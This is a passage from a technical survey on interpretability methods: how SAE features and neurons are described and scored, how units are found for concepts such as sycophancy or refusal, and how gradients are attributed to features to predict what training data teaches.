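2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
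3. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones.

Most current descriptions come from a version of the first step. An explainer, usually a language model from outside the experiment, receives the passages that activate the unit most strongly and often a few sampled from weaker ranges. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, offers such descriptions, written by default by GPT-4o-mini. Transluce, a research lab, has the explainer write several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score, which takes more computation. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared methods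 on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these selected descriptions were the best at identifying inputs that activate a neuron.

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. A common alternative is detection, in which a judge model reads a description and a held-out text and predicts only whether the unit fires on that text.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of the million tokens in a test set. Its description, "the word 'matey'", matches 400 tokens, and the unit fires on 380 of these.

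| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description matches | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Description does not match | 620 | 998,980 | 999,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of matching tokens on which the unit fires, here 380/400 = 0.95. Recall is the share of firing tokens that the description matches, here 380/1,000 = 0.38. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

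$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.38}{0.95 + 0.38} \approx 0.54.$$

The description is nearly always right when it applies, but it misses 62% of the tokens the unit responds to. If those 620 tokens are also pirate speech, the unit responds to pirate speech in general, and the developer has wrongly described it as responding to one word.

Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, would hide this. The description is wrong on only 640 tokens, so it is 99.94% accurate, but predicting that the unit never fires would be 99.9% accurate. SAE features are meant to fire rarely, so this problem affects nearly all of them.

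### How the strongest activations mislead

Suppose that the unit does represent pirate speech in general but responds most strongly to "matey". An explainer that sees only the 50 strongest activations will find "matey" in all of them, and will reasonably give the narrow description. Checking the description against the same 50 activations doesn't reveal the error, because much worse descriptions pass too:

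| Description | Tokens matched | Of these, unit fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Matches among the 50 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "matey" | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 50 |
| Pirate speech | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Informal English | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 50 |

Researchers have often tested descriptions by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this test measures only recall on those inputs, so it can't detect when a description is too general.

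OpenAI's procedure drew half of its test passages from the strongest activations and half at random, but the random half can easily miss that a description is too broad. Suppose a description matches all 1,000 firing tokens and 1,000 others, giving it a precision of 0.5. A random sample of 25 tokens has a 2.5% chance of including any of the wrong matches. In the other 97.5% of tests, the description scores the same as a perfect one.

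Oikarinen and colleagues turned these concerns into two sanity checks for the metrics. Both start from the correct labels for a unit's concept. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the positive labels, as if the description were too specific. The extra labels test adds wrong positive labels at random until there are twice as many positive labels, as if the description were too general. Both changes make the labels worse, so a good metric should give a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units, both on real units from vision and language models and on idealised simulated ones.

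The researchers also tested metrics on units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. In this test, a score of 1 means every correct description ranked above every incorrect one. The table gives results for some of the 18 metrics. The two middle columns show the percentage of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed | Ranking score, known units |
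|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No | 0.80 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No | 0.72 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No | 0.66 |

Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. The two correlation rows use the same formula on differently chosen test examples, and this difference alone gives one the best ranking score and the other one of the worst. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it also explains why Huang and colleagues had earlier found that descriptions with very high scores in OpenAI's test had relatively low F1 scores. A high simulation score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how they sampled the text.

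In other tests, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the researcher checks whether they activate the unit. This can reveal that a description is too general, but not that it is too specific. If the description is "the word 'matey'", nearly all of the new texts will activate the pirate unit, and none will be among the 620 cases the description misses. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on such tests alone.

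### From what fires a unit to what it does

Even a description with an F1 of 1 covers only what makes the unit fire, and the unit's effect can be quite different. An MLP neuron computes its activation with its input weights and adds a separate output vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Suppose the input weights detect pirate speech, but the output vector points along an arithmetic direction perpendicular to the pirate direction. "Pirate speech" would predict the neuron's activation perfectly, but ablating the neuron would reduce the reading along the arithmetic direction and leave the pirate reading unchanged.

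Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore gave the explainer evidence about outputs. VocabProj, one of their two methods, uses the model's output matrix $W_U$ to turn a unit's direction $v$ into token scores, much as Liu and Deng's test does:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description from them. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. A second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random prompts, runs it again with the unit held at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

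The team used two tests to compare these methods with descriptions from top activations, covering about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the model by amplifying the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge saw the three sets of texts and had to pick the one that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

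Descriptions based on top activations did better on the input test, while those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, this beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. VocabProj also works worse in early layers, whose activations are transformed by later layers before they affect which token the model chooses.

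The researchers read both kinds of description for 100 features that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the descriptions were similar. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and in another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the other. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. Disagreement may be more common among features in general, since these had all passed both tests.

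Output descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never fire on the texts used to collect examples and so get no description from them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that such features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Describing units only from example texts can therefore miss some of them, which would matter if the fine-tuning data activated those units.

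Ablation is a more direct causal check. When Liu and Deng removed features that had passed their test, the score of the top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that had not passed. These effects were measured at each feature's strongest activation and may be much smaller in ordinary text.

Liu and Deng also found that what a description should cover may depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features are closely tied to the input tokens that activate them, but almost none are tied to particular output tokens. The pattern reverses in late layers, and in the last layer more than half of the features promote a coherent group of tokens. The best available description of an early feature may therefore be what it responds to, and finding out what it causes may require running the rest of the model.

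A description that scores well at predicting when a unit fires may not predict the unit's effect. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that neurons described by OpenAI's method had little causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. A 2024 paper by Paulo and colleagues found that scores based on inputs were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions. Methods for controlling learning work by changing units, so the output test and ablation are more relevant to them than simulation or detection.

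### Describing a feature by steering a vision model

For models that take images, researchers can get a description of a feature by activating it and asking the model about it. A vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into activations and a language model that writes about them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave the encoder a plain white image, added one SAE feature's direction at every position of one layer, and asked the language model what it saw. Because the image was blank, any content in the answer should come from the feature or from the language model's own tendencies. To control for those tendencies, they also steered with random vectors and with the wrong features, and the resulting descriptions scored much worse.

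They tested this on the encoders of two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using dictionaries of 8,192 features. They compared it with showing the same language model the five images that activated a feature most, either with the inactive parts hidden or with a heatmap over the active parts. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each description. The score was the probability that such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did, so chance was 0.5.

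| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, inactive parts hidden | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmap | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Steering on top images, inactive parts hidden | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Steering on top images with heatmap | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone was worse than using the top images, but combining the two gave the best scores. Steering descriptions also improved as the language model's size increased from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Because this test uses pictures generated from the descriptions, it has the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues identified and can reward descriptions that are too specific.

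An explainer shown a feature's top images can mistakenly describe a more noticeable object that often appears alongside the feature, an error that steering avoids. For one feature, the top images led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of dense, thin branches with small dark berries. Photographs of branches often contain birds. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. With InternVL3, background features were described as animal features in 125 cases when using top images with heatmaps, compared with 19 when the inactive parts were hidden and none with steering. These figures do not show how common the error is overall, because the researchers chose features with large differences. But hiding the inactive parts clearly helped, and a text explainer might make a similar mistake when a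 unit responds to one word in a passage about something more striking.

Steering may be most useful as a check on the descriptions written from top images. Those descriptions tended to score better on the tests with generated pictures when they resembled the ones from steering. A developer could use this agreement to decide which descriptions to trust without labelling anything by hand.

### Explainers trained to take in a unit's vector

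Collecting top activations requires running the model on a large amount of text for every new dictionary. Several recent methods instead train an explainer to produce a unit's description directly from its direction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tests whether a model explains its own features better than another model does.

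The target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used SAE features from its residual stream. They put a feature's direction where the explainer normally receives a word's embedding, and asked which inputs activate the feature. They fine-tuned the explainer to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia description. If an explainer's activations differed in size from the target's, they added a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors into the explainer's.

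They tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out from training. A judge model scored how well each description agreed with the Neuronpedia one, and a simulator measured the correlation between predicted and real activations. They also applied the explainers to whole activations, which were not part of the training. To see how much the training helped, they compared the explainers with two baselines. One copied the description of the most similar training feature. The other, SelfIE, prompted a Llama without this training to define the vector and kept the best of five attempts. All scores in the table are out of 100.

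| Explainer | Agreement with labels | Simulation, held-out features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
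| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Llama explained its own features better than Qwen did, and it learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final agreement score, compared with 35% for Qwen. Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access". But two sibling models did just as well on agreement, so the advantage does not depend on the explainer and the target being the same model. It seems to depend on how similar their activations are, as Li and colleagues suggest. The 70B model's results support this, because its scores rose on every measure when the researchers first trained its projection to match the two models' activations.

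A similar advantage appeared in a task closer to causal description. The researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from another sentence, and trained explainers to predict whether and how the answer would change. After training, Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, while Llama's predictions about Qwen were right 54.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right only 5.0% of the time, so an ordinary model's account of its own workings is not a substitute for these methods.

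Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, released in August 2026, used a similar design with Gemma 3 models. They added the feature's direction to the explainer's activations at the layer the feature came from, over a span of tokens in a fixed prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations in that span, so $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength relative to those activations. They fine-tuned only the layers after this point, so the space that the direction belongs to did not change. They trained on Neuronpedia descriptions that a judge model had rated as specific and consistent with the examples.

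The score was the percentage of unseen features for which a judge decided that the new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. The 27-billion-parameter model, trained on 48,000 features from layer 16, scored 52.3% on a random sample of features with acceptable descriptions and 56.1% on a sample whose descriptions met a stricter standard. Without fine-tuning, it scored 1.6% and 1.2%. Training on just 1,500 features was enough to score 36.4% on the first sample. Scores were lower at later layers, with 26.7% at layer 53.

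The explainer also worked on a different dictionary for the same layer without new training, which is useful because dictionaries change often. To explain features from a smaller Gemma model, Meng and colleagues trained a matrix to convert between the two models' activations. On the first sample, the 27B explainer scored 18.2% on the 1B model's features, slightly above the 17.6% of an explainer built from the 1B model itself. On the 4B model's features, the 27B explainer scored 32.8%, below the 37.6% of the 4B model's own explainer. A more capable model can therefore sometimes make up for having different activations and explain a model's features better than that model can.

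Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with a label doesn't show that either description is correct. In their example, Neuronpedia describes a feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their explainer describes it as "forever". The feature's strongest activations were all on the word "forever", so disagreement may sometimes mean that the new description is better. In the Llama study's simulation test, the trained explainer likewise scored higher than the labels it had learned from, 45.1 to 43.3.

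These explainers receive the direction that a feature writes into the residual stream, but they are trained mostly on descriptions of what makes features fire. They may therefore be inferring a feature's inputs from evidence about its outputs. This probably works best for features that read and write similar directions, as Liu and Deng found for Gemma 2, and it gives no independent evidence of what the feature causes.

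*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the dependence on labels by testing each description on the target model. After a short round of training on Neuronpedia labels, the explainer writes several descriptions of each feature. Another model writes texts that fit each description, and the description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring description over one that scored clearly lower. A second round repeats this with descriptions from the improved explainer.

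He and colleagues tested two layers in each of three models and compared the results with Neuronpedia descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their explainer was best in all six cases at producing descriptions whose texts activate the feature. It was best in five of six on the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For example, it scored 71.0% on the output test in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, while the best rival scored 63.3%. The output result is encouraging because the explainer's training did not use output effects.

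Like other tests on generated text, however, the reward can be high even if the description covers only a small part of what the feature responds to, because one text with a strong activation is enough. A typical description is about the Dart programming language, in particular one named library, one named file and a class called "Zone". A text based on this description activated the feature at 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. The default Neuronpedia description, about coding syntax and web development, produced an activation of 0. The new description is clearly better at triggering the feature, but like "the word 'matey'", it might be precise and far too narrow. Finding out would require measuring its recall on ordinary text.

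### When one description fits many units

A description that is accurate and neither too broad nor too narrow may still not identify the unit, because other units may fit it equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and measured it in a public set of 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The set had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, from two models. On average, someone who had read a feature's label would still have to choose among about seven features.

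The 82% is probably not typical of a whole dictionary. Most of the most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the set seems to focus on a few grammatical topics. The labels are also short, about three words on average, and some of the experts' notes include distinctions, such as "algebra contexts", that are missing from the labels. McCann expects collisions to be at least as common in automatic descriptions, but did not test any. Collisions are also likely where a model represents one concept in several layers or an SAE has split one concept into several features.

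Neither detection nor simulation can reveal a collision. If two features fire on the same texts and have the same description, a detection test must give them the same score, which may be high. McCann proposes testing whether the description helps tell a feature from its closest neighbours. For each neighbour, the test takes one text on which only the feature fires and one on which only the neighbour fires. A judge that sees the description should rate the first text as more likely to activate the feature. A description that fits both equally would succeed about half the time. The test would require roughly 32 times the resources of a single detection score, and McCann reports no results. Such a test might show a developer trying to prevent pirate speech that "pirate speech" describes several features rather than one.

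Random baselines raise a more basic doubt about description scores. McCann cites Heap and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights got description scores similar to those of dictionaries trained on real models. McCann also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random baselines matched trained SAEs. The first result is probably because even an untrained network gives different words different activations. A feature can then fire reliably on one word and have an accurate description, even though the network has learned nothing about that word and doesn't use the feature.

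## Finding the units for a concept named in words

The methods described so far start with a unit and produce a description of it. A developer who wants to control training usually starts with a phrase, such as "sycophantic tone", and doesn't know which parts of the network represent it. To find them, the developer can search existing descriptions of units, generate examples of the concept and compute a direction from them, or change features and see which ones produce the concept. People often combine these methods.

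### Searching the descriptions

If an explainer has already described a dictionary, the search is short:

1. Convert the phrase and every description into embeddings, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
2. Rank the features by how close their descriptions are to the phrase.
3. Read the top results along with texts that activate each feature, and discard false matches.
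4. Use the decoder directions of the remaining features, singly or as a group.

Searching the descriptions takes no new examples, but every error in them carries over into the search. For example, a feature that makes the model flatter people might be described as "adjectives of praise", and a search for "sycophantic tone" could rank it low. The search also returns a closest match even when the dictionary has no suitable feature. It is most likely to fail for broad concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *AxBench* that Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss high-level abstractions.

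*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues, used feature descriptions to change what a classifier relied on before anyone proposed doing so at the scale of intentional design. To demonstrate their method, SHIFT, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier learned gender as a stand-in for profession, much as the two-neuron network learned pirate speech along with arithmetic. The researchers estimated which SAE features contributed most to the classifier's decision. People then read what each of these features represented and removed the ones irrelevant to profession. The edited classifier was much better at recognising professions when gender no longer predicted them.

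SHIFT needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses, and nobody had to think of the word "gender" beforehand. Because it considered only the features that the classifier used, there were few enough to inspect by hand. Inspecting them would probably be harder for a model that writes long answers, because many more features contribute to those answers.

### Generating examples from the phrase

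A language model can turn the phrase into labelled examples, which then give a difference-of-means vector or a probe. For traits, the most common recipe comes from work on "persona vectors" by Chen and colleagues, which *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarises. For sycophancy it would run as follows:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging sycophancy and the other discouraging it. It also writes forty questions and a rubric for a judge.
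2. The target model answers half of the questions under every system prompt, ten times each. This gives 1,000 sycophantic and 1,000 non-sycophantic attempts. The other questions are for evaluation.
3. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the developer discards answers that do not match their prompt.
4. The developer computes the difference-of-means vector from the remaining answers, using activations averaged over each answer's tokens.

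*Neural Transparency* (2025) applied a smaller version of the recipe to sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B. It kept answers to the encouraging prompts that the judge scored above 50 out of 100, and answers to the discouraging prompts that scored below 50. The filter matters because a model may ignore its system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which used the recipe to map 240 traits, required at least ten pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more.

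Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors remained effective on Llama 3 8B when other models, including small open ones, wrote the contrasting prompts.

AxBench generates examples for a much wider range of concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answers 72 instructions and works the concept into its answers. The 72 negative examples are ordinary answers to other instructions, and all concepts share them. Each example costs less than \$0.00006 to generate, so the data for one concept costs less than a cent.

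The negatives come from the model that the researchers want to steer, but the positives come from GPT-4o-mini, so a difference-of-means vector may partly represent the difference between the two models' writing. The persona recipe avoids this by having one model write both the positives and the negatives in answer to the same questions. To compute vectors for traits such as formality, Bhalla and colleagues likewise had GPT-4.1-mini write both the answers with the trait and the neutral ones.

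### Selecting features by what they do

Neither route guarantees that the unit affects the concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore propose an "output score", which takes one run of the model per feature:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the output matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and increase the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation.
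3. Find the token from the list that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

4. Subtract the value of $P$ without the intervention. On a neutral opening this value is close to zero, so it can usually be ignored.

A feature for "hair" in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" scored 0.000005. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school".

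When Arad and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features, the texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the promoted tokens. With features whose output scores were at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. High scores were more common in later layers, but filtering by score still helped within those layers.

This score tests whether a feature promotes its own tokens, so the developer still needs another way to connect the feature to a phrase. It also suits "hair" better than "sycophantic tone", which has no obvious list of tokens. For behaviours like this, one can measure the effect on whole answers, as Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, did for refusals:

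1. Shortlist the 300 features whose firing differs most between relevant prompts and neutral text.
2. Discard those that barely change the model's output probabilities.
3. Steer with each remaining feature at increasing strengths while the model answers 100 prompts.
4. Record the lowest strength that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points, leaving out answers that have become nonsense.

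This takes far more computation than calculating an output score, and the result depends on how well the developer can measure the behaviour. The keyword test that Khan and colleagues used detected only 57.5% of refusals.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

AxBench compares these routes on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 Neuronpedia descriptions for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The detection task is to recognise texts that contain the concept. Some texts without the concept are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

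The steering task tests whether a method can make a model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept, on how well it follows the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and five others to test it.

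The table shows averages over the four layers. AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
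| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Generated examples work well for detection, even with the SAE, whose score rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers choose the feature by its performance on the examples rather than by its description. However, a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914, so the synthetic texts must be fairly easy to tell apart. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect a subtle concept in real data.

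Good detectors were often poor at steering. The probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than an SAE feature, and choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept did not improve their steering. This matters for choosing a training intervention because filtering data or subtracting a concept score from the reward requires a good detector, while steering during fine-tuning requires a direction that changes the model's behaviour.

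The SAE's result may also overstate how well retrieval by description works, because each concept was the description of the feature under test, so nobody had to search for the feature. A developer who types their own phrase could easily get a worse match.

### The replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench tested many features that were unsuitable for steering. They repeated its steering test on the 9B model and averaged only over features whose output score passed a threshold.

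| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

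Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it comes from the filter. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase appeared when they repeated the test without a filter. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused this. The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average. In their earlier experiments, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The filter is a good way to avoid features that won't work, but it doesn't find replacements, so a developer whose concept belongs to a removed feature gains nothing from the higher average.

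In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the descriptions instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose firing best predicted it. They removed rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, although prompting was still better.

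Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features that closely match human labels may often be causal anyway. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the pipeline finds better features as well as better names. But the 50 best matches in a forum reflect what a dictionary does well and provide little evidence about a concept that a developer has chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for finished products.

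AxBench's average can hide answers that contain the concept but are otherwise poor. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only concepts for which every method reached a minimum rating for fluency and for following instructions. With a minimum of 1.0 out of 2, all 50 concepts in its test remained. Above 1.2 the number fell, and at 1.7 none was left. The ranking of the methods stayed the same as long as enough concepts remained to compare them, but the benchmark provides little evidence about steering that leaves answers nearly undamaged.

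### Why a phrase rarely has exactly one unit

A concept with a simple name, such as "bold text", may not match a single internal unit. Bhalla and colleagues found that a linear probe for one kind of formatting also responded to other kinds, like a general "style probe". SAE features were more specific but had less effect on the targeted formatting. The researchers think the SAE may have split bold text into several features, such as one for markdown and one for LaTeX, but they did not test this.

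As with pirate speech and arithmetic, unbalanced examples can mix two concepts in one vector, even if the overlap is only partial. Suppose bold text and tables have perpendicular directions $b$ and $t$, both of length 1. If 80% of the texts with bold also contain a table, compared with 20% of the texts without bold, the difference of means is

$$v = (b + 0.8t) - 0.2t = b + 0.6t.$$

The reading is then 0.6 for a table without bold text and 1 for bold text without a table. Penalising $v$ during training would therefore discourage tables as well as bold text. Matched examples would prevent this, provided the developer has thought of tables.

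Splitting has the opposite effect, because any single feature covers too little of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found, in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, that taking the highest-scoring features doesn't fully solve this. They ranked features by how differently they fired on positive and negative examples. In one test, they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random ones from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these random sets steered better than the original top 100. Some low-ranked features also pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept, as one would expect if the SAE had split the concept.

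Their solution is to start with the highest-ranked features and add each one's nearest neighbours, giving less weight to more distant ones. Across two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, this raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, typically by about one percentage point and at most by 4.5. The difference between their feature sets and an ordinary difference-of-means vector is larger. Even without the added neighbours, all four ranking methods beat the vector in five of the six combinations of model and task, whereas in AxBench a single SAE feature lost to it. The tasks differ, but using a group of features rather than one probably explains part of the reversal.

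Refusal seems to be spread over even more features. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Khan and colleagues tested 100 features from their shortlist, and 88 could each raise the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. Without a comparison with random features, it's unclear how many of the 88 represent refusal rather than just disturbing the model enough to make it refuse. Features with many close neighbours needed a smaller push, perhaps because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, so the features that are easiest to steer with may be among the least specific.

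The phrase naming a concept can also be ambiguous. "Sycophantic tone" might mean flattering the user, agreeing with false claims, or giving in when the user objects. A model could represent these separately, and searching for units cannot reveal which the developer wants to prevent.

### Checks before training on a link

Before using a link between a phrase and a set of units in training, the developer should check three things.

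A developer can test the link between a concept and its units by checking how well the units detect the concept in held-out texts. These texts should come from a different source than the ones that produced the link, and should include near misses, such as warm but honest feedback when the concept is sycophancy. The developer should also account for how rare the concept is. If half of the answers are sycophantic, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 95%. If only 1% are sycophantic, its precision falls to 16%, and a filter based on it would mostly remove answers that aren't sycophantic.

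If the direction has a causal effect on sycophancy, adding it should make the model more sycophantic and subtracting it should make it less so, at strengths that leave the answers fluent. Adding random directions of the same length, or unrelated features, shows how much of the change any disturbance would cause. It is also worth ablating the direction, because amplifying it can produce sycophancy even if the model does not normally rely on it.

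**Effect on related concepts.** The developer should list related concepts in advance and measure them in the same steered answers. These concepts are at risk because features overlap, a problem Miller and colleagues tried to reduce. Published tests of feature selection often omit this measurement, and Khan and colleagues leave it to future work. For sycophancy, the list should include politeness, warmth and agreement with users who are right. A direction that just makes the model disagree more often would reduce sycophancy in the steering test, but training on it could teach the model to reject correct statements too.

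## Predicting which concepts a dataset will teach

Once a model's units have descriptions, a developer can start with the training data instead of a phrase and look for the units that the data would strengthen. The descriptions of those units list the concepts the data is likely to teach, which may include some that nobody had thought of.

### Splitting a gradient into features

In its pirate example, Goodfire divided the gradient from one text among SAE features. Let $h_t$ be the residual stream at token $t$, and let $g_t = \partial L/\partial h_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to it. A feature with direction $d_f$ and activation $z_{t,f}$ then gets the score

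$$A_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,f}\,\langle d_f, g_t\rangle,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The inner product $\langle d_f, g_t\rangle$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so training promotes features with negative scores and discourages those with positive scores.

This example uses only the two positions in "that be twelve, matey" from which the model predicts "twelve" and "matey". It sets the pirate direction to (1, 0) and the arithmetic direction to (0, 1).

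| | Before "twelve" | Before "matey" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−0.2, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.1) | |
| Pirate activation | 1 | 2 | |
| Pirate activation × inner product | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Arithmetic activation | 2 | 0 | |
| Arithmetic activation × inner product | −1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

Both averages are negative, so this text promotes both concepts, and it promotes pirate speech one and a half times as strongly as arithmetic.

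Training changes weights rather than activations, but the two are closely connected. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x_t$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. For one token, the gradient for $W$ is $g_t x_t^\top$. A training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes what the layer adds for some new input $x$ by

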